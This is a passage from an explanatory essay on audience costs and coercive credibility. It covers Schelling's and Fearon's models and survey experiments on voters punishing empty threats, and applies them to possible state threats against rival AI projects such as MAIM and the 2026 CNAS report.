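# Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public Threats Against Foreign AI Projects

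## What are audience costs, and why would anyone threaten a foreign AI project?

An audience cost is the domestic political penalty a leader suffers for making a public threat and then failing to carry it out. Political scientists use the concept to explain how governments sometimes make threats that the other side believes, even though neither side can read the other's intentions. James Fearon gave the idea its modern form in 1994, and researchers have since looked for the penalty in survey experiments, histories of particular crises and statistics on disputes between states, with mixed results. In recent years, several writers on security and technology have discussed threats to sabotage or bomb a rival country's most advanced AI projects. Such threats are hard to believe, and audience costs might or might not make them more credible.

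### The basic terms

Suppose a country is building a dam on a river, and the president of the country downstream announces on television that her air force will destroy the dam if the upstream government closes its gates. She has made a threat, a statement that she will impose some harm if the other side does, or fails to do, a particular thing. The gates are still open, so she is attempting deterrence, preventing an act that has not yet happened. If the gates were already closed and she were demanding that the upstream government reopen them, she would be attempting compellence, the economist Thomas Schelling's word for threats meant to stop or reverse something already under way. Scholars generally consider compellence harder because the target has to give something up publicly.

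Her threat is credible to the degree that the upstream government believes she will send the bombers. That belief depends largely on a guess about her resolve, meaning her willingness to accept the consequences of carrying out the threat, such as lost pilots and retaliation. The upstream government cannot observe her resolve directly, and her speech reveals little about it, because a president who would never order the raid has every reason to give the same speech. She needs a commitment device, which is anything that changes her later incentives so that carrying out the threat becomes the better choice. For instance, she could deposit a large sum with a neutral bank and forfeit it if the gates close and she does nothing.

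Her own voters may take the bank's place by punishing her if she backs down. Suppose, with invented figures, that the neighbour closes the dam's gates and she doesn't bomb it. If she had never mentioned the dam, she would lose 5 points of public approval, because the river is low and the neighbour has pushed the country around. If she had promised to destroy the dam, she would lose 12 points. The audience cost is the difference, 7 points.

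The other 5 points are the penalty for looking weak, which a leader may suffer without having threatened anybody. This penalty gives her some reason to bomb the dam, but the upstream government could have estimated it before she spoke, and her speech did not add to it. Only the 7 points come from the threat, so only they can give the upstream government a new reason to believe her. Foreign governments may also trust her less after she backs down. That matters too, but "audience cost" here covers only the penalty at home.

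The same subtraction applies to AI. If a Chinese laboratory overtook every American one, an American president might well lose support whether or not he had issued a warning. Whether a warning would bind him depends on how much more support he would lose for having given it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued that governments should be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, because he feared the technology itself, whoever owned it. The best-known proposal about rival states came in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear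 attack without suffering one in return.

Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project. The sabotage ranges in severity from covertly degrading a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, to firing missiles at data centres. The threat applies to an aggressive bid for unilateral dominance through AI, and ordinary commercial work is not supposed to trigger it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

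They had two reasons for expecting states to act on the threat. First, a rival that builds superintelligence may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and the system may endanger everyone if the rival loses control. A state that takes both possibilities seriously would rather sabotage the project than wait to see which happens. Second, they argued that sabotage is relatively easy because an advanced AI project can be attacked at many points. They concluded that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not anyone has announced it.

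The nuclear analogy is looser than the name implies. A government that retaliates after a nuclear attack has already suffered the harm it hoped to prevent. Under MAIM a government has to strike first, in peacetime, on the strength of a forecast about what a piece of software will be able to do. (Critics have also asked what exactly would count as a bid for dominance, a difficulty that bears on whether such a threat can have a clear red line.)

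The motive for such a threat also depends on how large an advantage the first state to succeed would gain. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the American military, warn that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes dangerous when governments expect the winner to enjoy an overwhelming and lasting lead. AGI is usually defined as AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. They propose that the United States instead make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, a strategy they call "AGI Rideout". A state that could ride out a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to bomb the rival's data centres, so other governments would have less reason to believe its threats to do so.

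### The CNAS report and its reception

The proposal to prepare for such action reached a wider public in the late summer of 2026, though press coverage somewhat distorted it. On 27 August the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with close ties to past administrations, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama White House. Stokes does not judge whether or when AGI will arrive. For the sake of analysis, he assumes that it is imminent or already exists, and considers the choices Washington and Beijing would face as each came closer to it. He doubts that the first country to build AGI would automatically dominate the other, since it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power at an acceptable cost, and it might fail to do so.

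His summary closes with nine recommendations to American policymakers. Most concern topics such as export policy, diplomatic channels, and tracking the inputs and performance of frontier systems. Two bear on interference with a Chinese project: holding a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. None of the nine calls for a military strike or for a president to threaten one.

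Stokes does discuss force as an option, according to passages that journalists quoted from the study. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as saying that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". In the passage quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes ranks missile and bomb attacks last, as the most dangerous option and the one with the greatest risk of escalation. Listing and ranking a government's options is different from urging it to launch such attacks.

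At an online event on 3 September, Stokes moved closer to practical preparation by saying that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other parts of the American government should start working out what intelligence would justify actions of this kind. Headlines over the following days presented this request for preparatory study as a call to bomb. Wilkins described the recommended exercise as "readiness drills". He also wrote that Stokes assumes AGI to be inevitable, although Stokes's summary expressly leaves that question open.

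Readers in Beijing could easily have taken the stronger version for the real one. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, likened talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism, pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons, and declared that "China will not let this fantasy succeed." It also noted that people move between CNAS and the American government, and suggested that the study's ideas could later become official policy. That suspicion is understandable, but a think tank's author does not put a president's standing at risk. If China built AGI next year and Washington did nothing, voters could not accuse the president of breaking a promise, because Stokes never made one on his behalf.

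### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Data centres have already come under military attack, though for a different reason. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three facilities run by Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the company confirmed structural damage and interrupted power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. She writes that Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps then issued a target list naming dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American firms.

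These were acts of wartime retaliation. The United States and Israel were already attacking Iran in Operation Epic Fury, and Iranian state media said the facility in Bahrain was struck because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran had not announced a limit on AI development that Amazon or the American government then crossed. The target list was closer to a public threat against data centres, but it was also part of the war and concerned what the facilities did for the American side.

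The episode lends some support to the claim that the attacks MAIM relies on are feasible. Relatively cheap drones disrupted expensive installations, and the Brookings researchers note that large data centres are hard to conceal and that an attacker can take a computing cluster offline by disabling its cooling systems, transformers or generators. The episode is much weaker evidence that a government would be willing to attack. Iran was under bombardment when it struck, so it had already suffered many of the consequences that would deter a government at peace, and it hit buildings in third countries. An American strike on Chinese soil would start a new conflict between nuclear powers.

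### Has any government made such a threat?

As of early October 2026, no government appears to have publicly threatened to attack a rival's AI development as such. The closest statements are the Iranian target list, which served another purpose, and the proposals of private authors. After the CNAS study appeared, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) logged the idea in its public monitor of AI incidents. The OECD's entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, classes it as a hazard and records that no incident has occurred. An AI system wrote the entry, so it deserves little weight on its own, but it is consistent with the rest of the public record. The United States and China had meanwhile moved toward diplomacy. Their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

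Governments may have exchanged private warnings, which might deter but cannot create an audience cost, because the voters who are supposed to punish a retreat never heard the threat. MAIM, as proposed, cannot create one either, because it is a standing danger that every AI power is assumed to understand without an announcement. Public threats against AI projects are therefore only a possible policy so far, and the evidence on whether audience costs could make them credible has to come from threats over other matters.

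### Why a rival might not believe it

A government considering a strike has to weigh the harm the strike would prevent, adjusted for the chance that it fails, against the harm it might cause. Suppose stopping a Chinese project is worth 100 to an American president on some scale, and bombing has a 40 per cent chance of stopping it. The expected gain is 40. If the expected harm, including the risk of a wider war, is 60, the president is better off doing nothing unless the penalty for backing down exceeds 20. Chinese leaders can make a similar estimate, and if they reach a similar answer, they will discount the threat.

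Several of these quantities look unfavourable to the side making the threat. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, said in response to the CNAS study that strikes on Chinese data centres would risk a shooting war between two nuclear-armed powers. The gain from a strike is also uncertain. The project might have been further from success than American intelligence believed, or its engineers might have stored copies of the model elsewhere. If Stokes's doubts about turning AGI into power are justified, even a successful strike would be worth less.

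Covert sabotage is cheaper, so a threat to use it is easier to believe. But voters are less able to see it, which makes it harder for a leader to stake their reputation on using it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would answer that the example understates the stakes. If a rival's superintelligence threatens the survival of other states, stopping it is worth far more than 100, and a government would strike without any pressure from its voters. On that view, audience costs are unnecessary. If a strike carried a serious chance of nuclear war, on the other hand, no plausible loss of approval would make striking the better choice. A domestic penalty can change the decision only between those extremes, when a president is reluctant to strike but not overwhelmingly so, and the rival does not know how reluctant.

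## How does a penalty for retreat make a threat believable?

A leader can gain by arranging to be punished for retreating, even though leaders usually like to keep their options open. Schelling (1956) explained why in *An Essay on Bargaining*, using the example of a man buying a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and suppose the seller would accept as little as $16,000. Any price in between leaves both of them better off than no sale. The buyer can declare that he will never pay more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him because she knows he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house.

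Schelling's buyer solves the problem by making his declaration true. He signs an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would now leave him $4,000 worse off than walking away, since he would gain $1,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. Once the seller has seen the contract, she can sell at $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer has saved money by making one of his own options worse, which illustrates Schelling's point that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

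In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of a famous game theory book he had not read. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what other people decide. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea at work. It also suited the American government, which had taken on security commitments around the world after 1945 and needed other governments to believe that it would go to war over them (Reiter, 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*).

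Governments usually can't sign enforceable bets, but Schelling noticed that they often use public opinion for the same purpose. Before a negotiation, national representatives make statements that stir up their own public against any concession. Union officials do something similar when they persuade their members that the employer can easily afford a wage of $2. The employer then knows that the officials might lose their positions if they accepted $1.60.

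The tactic works only if the other side sees the commitment, the leader's public learns both what she demanded and how the matter ended, and the commitment is hard to undo. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer the man holding the buyer's bet a modest sum to cancel it, but that this would be much more expensive if the buyer had made bets with many people. A foreign government would similarly struggle to persuade a whole electorate to forgive its president. Schelling also cautioned that in practice neither side may know exactly how strong a commitment is, that democratic and totalitarian governments may differ in their ability to make one, and that a bargainer may bind himself to a demand the other side cannot meet.

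### Fearon's crisis game

A president in a crisis becomes bound gradually, as more people hear her threats and wait to see what she will do, unlike Schelling's buyer, who is bound as soon as he signs. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models this process as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side waits for the other to give up while the harm from waiting grows.

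*Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt, 2014) describes Fearon's game. Two states want the same prize. At every moment each leader can attack, quit or escalate, where escalating means staying in the public confrontation. If either leader attacks, they fight a war that both expect to leave them worse off than if the dispute had never arisen. If one leader quits, the other takes the prize, and the quitter incurs an audience cost that has been growing since the confrontation began. Each leader knows how much a war would harm her own side but has only a rough idea of how much it would harm the other.

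Suppose each of the two governments quarrelling over the dam values control of the river at 10 and expects a war to leave it 8 worse off. The downstream president's audience cost grows by 2 a week and the upstream prime minister's by 1. After four weeks, quitting would leave the president 8 worse off, the same as a war, and from then on she would rather fight than quit. The prime minister reaches that point after eight weeks.

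If both leaders knew all these figures, the prime minister would give in on the first day. He can foresee that the president will never quit after the fourth week, and that he would then rather quit and lose 4 than fight and lose 8. The president can foresee this too, so she has no reason to quit earlier. Since he will give in anyway, he does best to do it before he has run up any penalty.

Leaders in a real crisis don't know each other's figures. The president can't tell whether the prime minister is holding out because he is willing to fight or because he hopes she will quit first. But the leaders who drop out are the ones unwilling to fight, so the longer he stays, the more likely it is that he is willing. Eventually the penalties are so large that any leader still in the contest prefers war to quitting, and the crisis ends in an attack. Staying in the contest is informative because a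 leader who dreads war takes a serious risk by approaching this point. The same risk means that two governments can end up fighting even though each would at first have given up the river to avoid war.

### Which side backs down?

Fearon found that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. One reason is that a leader whose penalty grows rapidly soon reaches the point at which she won't quit. The other depends on how likely her opponent must be to quit for her to stay in the contest until then, which Özyurt calculates for his own version of the game. Let c be the weekly growth of the president's penalty, v the value of the prize and t the number of weeks so far. Waiting adds c per week to her penalty, but if the prime minister quits in the meantime, she gains v and escapes the accumulated penalty ct. Waiting is therefore just worthwhile if his weekly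 chance of quitting is c/(v + ct).

With the figures above, that chance is 20 per cent a week at the start and about 11 per cent after four weeks. The prime minister's penalty grows half as fast, so at the start he is willing to wait even if the president's chance of quitting is only 10 per cent a week. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its plan, each leader quits at the rate that makes the other just willing to wait. The prime minister therefore initially quits at twice the president's rate.

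This result assumes that only the side that quits suffers a penalty, that the penalty grows steadily, and that each government can see how fast the other's penalty is growing. If the prime minister didn't know that the president's voters would punish her for quitting, the penalty would make her more likely to fight without making him more likely to give way.

Fearon also concluded that leaders of every kind would want to be able to generate large audience costs, but Özyurt disagrees. He keeps the rules of the game but assumes that some leaders will never back down, for reasons unrelated to the cost of the war. A leader with a weak domestic audience quits at a faster rate, so if he hasn't quit after several weeks, his rival has more reason to think he is one of the stubborn ones. Özyurt finds that this reputation is worth more than the other side's audience costs when z/(1 − z) is greater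 than v/w, where z is the initial chance that a leader is stubborn, v is the value of the prize and w is the cost of war. If the prize is worth 10 and a war would cost 40, the president's fast-growing penalty becomes a handicap once each side thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the other will never yield. A penalty that starts higher but grows no faster still helps her in his model. A dispute between nuclear powers over an AI project could well fall in this range, because a war would cost so much more than the prize is worth.

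Fearon's second, more surprising conclusion is that once a crisis has begun, the observable balance of military power and of interests has no direct effect on who backs down, because both sides already took it into account when deciding whether to start the crisis. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) works through the consequences in a simpler game with four steps. A challenger decides whether to threaten, a defender decides whether to answer with its own threat, the challenger decides whether to act, and the defender decides whether to fight.

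Suppose everyone knows that the downstream country's farms would fail without the river. An upstream government with only a mild wish to close the gates won't try it, because it expects a fight. The governments that do try are unusually determined, so the president's warning is relatively likely to fail, even though she obviously has a strong interest in the river. Suppose instead that her air force is known to be far superior. Her neighbours will tend to challenge her only over things she may not care about, such as an empty island. When she makes it clear that she does care, they are likely to withdraw, because they already knew about her air force but not how much she wanted the island.

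Fearon tested these predictions on 58 crises since 1885 in which one state tried to protect another from attack. The predictions fit the cases fairly well, though the results for one variable were anomalous. The argument assumes that the relevant facts were visible in advance, so a weapon revealed during a crisis could still change the outcome. Chinese leaders who begin an AI project knowing what American bombers can do have presumably already taken the bombers into account. Reminding them would give them no new information, so an American president would have to convince them that she was willing to use the bombers.

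Fearon inferred from the result on domestic audiences that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly and clearly than authoritarian states. He suggested that this might ease the security dilemma between democracies, in which each state's defensive preparations frighten the other into arming as well. The inference also assumes that elected leaders face larger or more visible penalties than autocrats do, which the mathematics does not establish. The game contains two penalties that grow at different rates, and it is an empirical question which kind of government has the faster-growing one.

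### Changing what a leader will do and revealing who she is

An audience cost can make a threat more credible through commitment, by changing what the leader will do if the rival ignores the threat. It can also provide information that helps the rival work out what kind of leader is making the threat. According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, scholars of international relations often confused these two effects until Fearon separated them in a later article.

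Suppose an American president has publicly threatened to strike a Chinese AI project if work on it continues. Let w be her net payoff from striking, and let 0 be her payoff from accepting the project without having made a threat, which already includes any support she would lose for looking weak. She knows w, but the Chinese government knows only that w is equally likely to be any value between −10 and 2. If she backs down after making the threat, her payoff is −a, where a is the audience cost. If the project continues, she will therefore strike when w is at least −a.

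In *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, Tomz (2009) uses a similar game, in which the target considers whether the other leader would find war or a humiliating retreat more painful. He also reports survey evidence that voters disapprove of empty threats. In the present example, the possible payoffs span 12 units, of which 2 + a lie above −a, so the chance of a strike is (2 + a)/12. This chance rises from 2/12 (about 17 per cent) with no audience cost to 6/12 (50 per cent) with an audience cost of 4.

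The Chinese government gets 10 if it continues and escapes a strike, −15 if it continues and the president strikes, and 0 if it stops. If the chance of a strike is p, continuing is worth 10(1 − p) − 15p on average, or 10 − 25p. This is negative when p is above 40 per cent, so the government stops if it thinks p is that high.

| Audience cost (a) | Chance of a strike | Average value of continuing | What the Chinese government does |
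|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 5.8 | Continues |
| 2 | 33% | 1.7 | Continues |
| 4 | 50% | −2.5 | Stops |

The threat works only when the audience cost exceeds 2.8, and a smaller audience cost does harm. With an audience cost of 2, a strike is twice as likely as it would be with no penalty, and the project continues anyway. A president whose w is −1 then bombs a project she would have preferred to leave alone, while a president whose w is −8 backs down and loses 2 without stopping the project.

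The rise from 17 to 50 per cent is entirely due to commitment. A president with a positive w would have struck without any penalty, and one with a w below −4 will back down despite it. But a president with a w between −4 and 0, a third of the range, will attack a project she would have accepted without the penalty.

The example starts after the threat has been made and assumes that the Chinese government considers every value of w as likely as it did before. In a full equilibrium, the Chinese government would also learn from the president's choice to threaten. A president whose w is −9 knows that she won't strike, so she has a good reason to keep quiet if she thinks the Chinese government may continue. Suppose every president with a w below −7 keeps quiet. The remaining range is 9 wide, and 6 of it lies above −4, so a president who makes the threat has a 67 per cent chance of carrying it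 out. The chance is higher because the most reluctant presidents no longer make the threat, while the penalty is still 4.

This extra information can also disappear. If everybody expects the Chinese government to stop whenever it hears a threat, even the president whose w is −9 will make one, because she loses nothing by making a threat that works. The government then learns nothing about her from the threat, and the chance of a strike is 50 per cent again. In this case 50 per cent is enough to make the government stop. Where it isn't, the rival will sometimes carry on despite the threat, and the most reluctant presidents will have more reason to hesitate before making one.

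### Tying hands and sinking costs

A president can also try to prove her resolve by spending money up front. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) called this sinking costs and compared it with tying hands, his term for using audience costs. A leader who mobilises troops bears the expense whether or not the rival gives way and whether or not she eventually fights, while one who ties her hands is penalised only if she fails to follow through.

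A purely sunk cost cannot commit anyone. Slantchev (2004) notes that the money is already gone when a leader chooses between war and retreat, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the president in the example spent 4 on an exercise far from China, she would still strike only if w were at least 0. The exercise can help her only by revealing how much she cares about stopping the project. Suppose a successful threat would be worth 5 to a president who has no intention of striking. An exercise costing 3 wouldn't prove much, because she would spend 3 to get 5. It would have to cost more than 5, so that only a president who cared more about stopping the project would pay for it.

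In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never create a cost and then fail to respond when the other side challenges them. With sunk costs, this is because the signal has to be too expensive for a bluffer. The reasoning is less obvious with tied hands, and is easiest to see if the president can choose how much to stake and can't be sure how the rival will respond. Suppose a successful threat is again worth 5 to her, and there is a 50% chance that the Chinese government will continue even if it is certain she will strike.

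A president whose w is −9 can gain on average from bluffing if she stakes only 2. Half the time she gains 5, and half the time she backs down and loses 2. The Chinese government can work this out, so it discounts threats with such small stakes. But a president who would strike has no reason to stop at 2, since she doesn't expect to incur the penalty. She can raise the stake to 6, perhaps by announcing a deadline on television. If the president whose w is −9 copied her, she would lose on average, because she would gain 5 half the time and lose 6 the other half. A stake of 6 is worthwhile only for presidents with a w of −5 or more, and all of them would rather strike than lose 6. The Chinese government can then believe a threat with a large stake and treat one with a smaller stake as a bluff.

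The same figures help to explain Fearon's other main finding, that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. A president whose w is −3 gains 5 if her threat works. If it fails, she strikes and loses 3. Her average payoff is 1, compared with 0 for staying silent. A threat that ties her hands costs her nothing when it works, whereas she would bear a sunk cost every time. But 58 per cent of possible presidents would now make the threat, and the government would continue anyway in half of those cases. The overall chance of a strike is therefore 29 per cent, compared with 17 per cent if no president could tie her hands. The additional strikes come from presidents who would otherwise have left the project alone, and who would still have been free to do so after sinking a cost.

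"Better on average" here refers to the leader's own payoff. War deaths lower that payoff only to the extent that she cares about them, so a president could rationally accept a gamble that most of her citizens would refuse.

Fearon recognised that the result on bluffing is a puzzle, because real leaders do sometimes seem to bluff, yet the reasoning that rules it out in the model seems to apply to them too. Part of the answer may be that most real signals don't fit neatly into either category. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that mobilising an army both sinks costs and ties hands. The government pays for the mobilisation whatever happens, but the mobilised army is also more likely to win, which makes fighting more attractive. In his model, which includes both effects, bluffing is possible in equilibrium.

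In the worked example, suppose that moving bombers within range of China raised the president's payoff from striking by 4. She would then strike if her original w was at least −4, and the chance of a strike would be 50 per cent, the same as with an audience cost of 4, without any voter having to punish her. In the 2004 draft of his article, Slantchev concludes that this undermines the claim that democracies have an advantage in signalling, since any government with an army can tie its hands this way. The method is also risky, because two governments can each mobilise enough to become willing to fight but too little to make the other back down. They may then go to war even though neither still doubts the other's resolve.

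## Do voters punish leaders who threaten and then back down?

Fearon's models assume a penalty for retreat. The natural way to test whether voters impose one would be to collect cases in which leaders backed down and see how much support they lost.

That method runs into a selection effect, as the political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued in 2001. Leaders make fewer empty threats when voters would punish them severely, so the record underrepresents the largest penalties. In a hypothetical group of a hundred leaders tempted to bluff, fifty would lose 2 points of approval if they had to retreat and fifty would lose 12, so the average penalty is 7. The leaders with more to lose are more careful. If ten leaders from the first group retreat and only one from the second, a historian who finds all eleven cases will put the average penalty at about 3.

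Even a complete list of retreats would show only how much support leaders had after backing down, not how much they would have had if they had never made the threat. A survey experiment can measure both. Researchers write two versions of a short story, called a vignette, and randomly assign each person one to read. The two groups are otherwise alike on average, so any large difference in their opinion of the leader must come from the difference between the stories.

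### Tomz's experiment

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, reported the first direct evidence of this kind, from a survey of 1,127 American adults in 2004. Everyone read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the president said that the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president said that American forces would push the invaders out if the attack continued, but sent none when it did. In both versions the invasion succeeded and no American fought, so the only difference was what the president had said beforehand. Respondents then rated how the president had handled the situation.

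Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher among those who had read about the empty threat. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motive and military strength, and whether its victory would harm American interests. The penalty appeared under a wide range of these conditions, so it probably did not depend on the details of one scenario.

In some versions, the president made a show of force or used limited force before backing down. Voters punished these retreats more than retreats from verbal threats alone. This loosely fits Fearon's assumption that the penalty grows as a crisis goes on, although the presidents in Tomz's scenarios escalated instead of merely holding out.

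The penalty was also larger among politically active citizens. This matters because a leader has little to fear from people who disapprove of her but never vote, give money or contact their representatives.

Tomz asked people why they disapproved. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) summarises his results, reporting that 72 per cent said it was because the president had said one thing and done another. The figure is 61 per cent without the respondents who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation. Most people were worried about their country's reputation abroad, while a minority thought that a leader should keep her word as a matter of principle. Tomz called this evidence preliminary, and people are not always good at explaining their own reactions. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) also objects that vignettes like Tomz's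 don't separate several possible reasons for disapproval. A president who makes an empty threat has broken her word, but she has also shown poor judgement and a readiness to use force, and a voter could dislike any of the three.

The "stay out" version has its own weakness, because Tomz's president made a public statement and stuck to it, whereas a leader who never makes a threat might say nothing. If voters like leaders who do as they say, some of the 16 points may be a reward for the president's consistency, and the gap between retreat and silence may be smaller. Levy and his co-authors note this ambiguity in how researchers usually describe the "don't threaten" option.

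### The same experiment in seven democracies

Most survey experiments on international relations use American respondents, so the penalty might have been peculiar to Americans. To check, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, ran the same experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States in early 2023. They chose countries from different regions that varied in military spending and other factors that might affect the results. They registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to report only the results they liked. About 2,000 people in each country read either the story in which the leader stayed out or the one in which the leader made an empty threat.

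Backing down reduced approval in all seven countries. The study's supplement, *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, reports losses on a seven-point scale of 0.91 points in Germany, 0.87 in Brazil, 0.75 in Israel, 0.65 in Japan, 0.64 in the United States, 0.52 in Nigeria and 0.29 in India. The average loss was 0.66, about the same as if a third of respondents had each moved two steps down the scale and the rest had not moved. This is a moderate effect, about a third of the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers varied.

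All seven countries are democracies, because the researchers took the theory to apply to democratic leaders. Other researchers have asked Chinese citizens similar questions. The respondents in the seven countries came from online panels and had to pass attention checks, so they probably read about the broken threat more carefully than most people read the news.

The American result is less than half the 1.36 points found in the earlier American study that the researchers were repeating. The earlier estimate came from only 451 people and is much less precise, but sampling error is unlikely to explain all of the difference. Splitting the penalty into its parts gives a better explanation.

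### Inconsistency and belligerence

The earlier study, *Decomposing Audience Costs* (Kertzer and Brutger 2016), starts from the observation that a president who backs down differs from one who stays out both in making a threat and in failing to carry it out. Some voters dislike leaders who threaten other countries with war, and they would think less of her even if she kept her word.

To separate the two reactions, the experiment needs a third story, in which the president makes the threat and then carries it out. Call average approval S when the president stays out, F when she threatens and then fights, and R when she threatens and then retreats. The belligerence cost, public disapproval of a leader for threatening or using force at all, is S − F. The inconsistency cost, the part of the disapproval caused by the gap between words and deeds, is F − R. Together they make up the audience cost:

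S − R = (S − F) + (F − R)

In the original American sample, the total of 1.36 consisted of a belligerence cost of 0.56 and an inconsistency cost of 0.80. About two-fifths of the apparent punishment for backing down was therefore punishment for threatening force at all. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the traditional experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency.

Bassan-Nygate and her co-authors also included the third story. The table gives differences in approval on the seven-point scale, so a negative number means the first of the two leaders was less popular.

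| Sample | Retreated, compared with stayed out (R − S) | Fought, compared with stayed out (F − S) | Retreated, compared with fought (R − F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −0.87 | −0.07 | −0.79 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| India | −0.29 | +0.53 | −0.82 |
| Israel | −0.75 | −0.55 | −0.20 |
| Japan | −0.65 | +0.08 | −0.73 |
| Nigeria | −0.52 | +1.44 | −1.96 |
| United States, 2023 | −0.64 | +0.38 | −1.02 |
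| Average of the seven | −0.66 | +0.19 | −0.85 |
| United States, Kertzer and Brutger | −1.36 | −0.56 | −0.80 |

In every country studied, leaders who retreated were less popular than leaders who fought. Reactions to belligerence varied. Germans and Israelis preferred a leader who stayed out to one who threatened and fought, while Indians, Nigerians and Americans preferred the leader who fought. The average effect of belligerence, 0.19, is statistically indistinguishable from zero and is a poor guide to any particular country.

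The table also shows that the American audience cost was smaller in 2023 because voters no longer objected to the threat, not because they had become more forgiving of a president who failed to carry it out. Between the two studies, Americans went from disliking the belligerent president to liking her, a change of 0.94 points. The researchers tentatively suggest that the war in Ukraine had made intervention against an invader more popular. The gap between retreating and fighting grew from 0.80 to 1.02.

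People's general attitude to military force accounts for some of this variation. The researchers scored respondents from 1 to 5 on hawkishness, and their estimates imply that threatening and then fighting lowers a leader's approval by 0.46 points among the most dovish people and raises it by 0.90 among the most hawkish. Backing down instead of fighting lowers it by 0.39 points among the doves and 1.35 among the hawks. Together, these effects mean that both groups punish an empty threat, by 0.85 and 0.45 points respectively, and the data do not reliably show that one group punishes it more. But their reasons differ. The doves mostly wish the leader had never made the threat, and she can't win them back by going to war.

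### Do voters care about consistency or about the policy?

The Nigerian "inconsistency cost" of 1.96 points must include some disagreement with the policy as well as disapproval of inconsistency. It compares a leader who threatened and fought with one who threatened and did nothing. Nigerian respondents evidently wanted their government to stop the invasion, so inaction would have annoyed many of them even without a threat.

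Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies?*, asked whether audiences care more about leaders keeping their word or about the policy itself. His experiment concerned trade, where a government can break an international agreement by restricting imports. People without firm views on trade disapproved when they learned that the policy violated an agreement, but those who already had an opinion reacted much less, since they judged the government mainly by whether it had done what they wanted.

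An agreement on imports is very different from a threat of war, but the result suggests that a threat most affects how voters judge a president when they have no settled opinion of their own and hold her to her word. Voters who think attacking a Chinese data centre would be madness will probably be relieved if she backs down, while those who wanted the attack all along will be angry whether or not she had threatened it.

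Levy and colleagues found a better way to isolate the effect of inconsistency. If voters dislike broken commitments as such, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Abraham Lincoln, for example, promised in 1861 not to invade the South and later sent an army into Virginia, and Woodrow Wilson campaigned on having kept the United States out of the First World War, then took it in a few months later. In the experiment, the president either promised to stay out or made a threat, and then either fought or did not. The researchers called fighting after a promise to stay out "backing in" and doing nothing after a threat "backing out". Besides the four groups who read these versions, two more read versions in which the president explained the change of course. Each of the six groups had between 365 and 378 members.

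Four outcomes make it possible to separate a taste for consistency from a taste for war. Let f be the approval that a president gains by using force and s the approval she loses by breaking her word. A president who has threatened does better by f + s if she fights than if she retreats. One who has promised to stay out does better by only f − s if she fights than if she keeps out. Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives 2s, and voters' opinion of the war drops out. For instance, if fighting after a threat is worth 2 points and fighting after a promise is worth nothing, then f and s are both 1. A researcher who looked only at threats would have credited both points to consistency. (The calculation assumes that voters mind both kinds of broken word equally, which may be false.)

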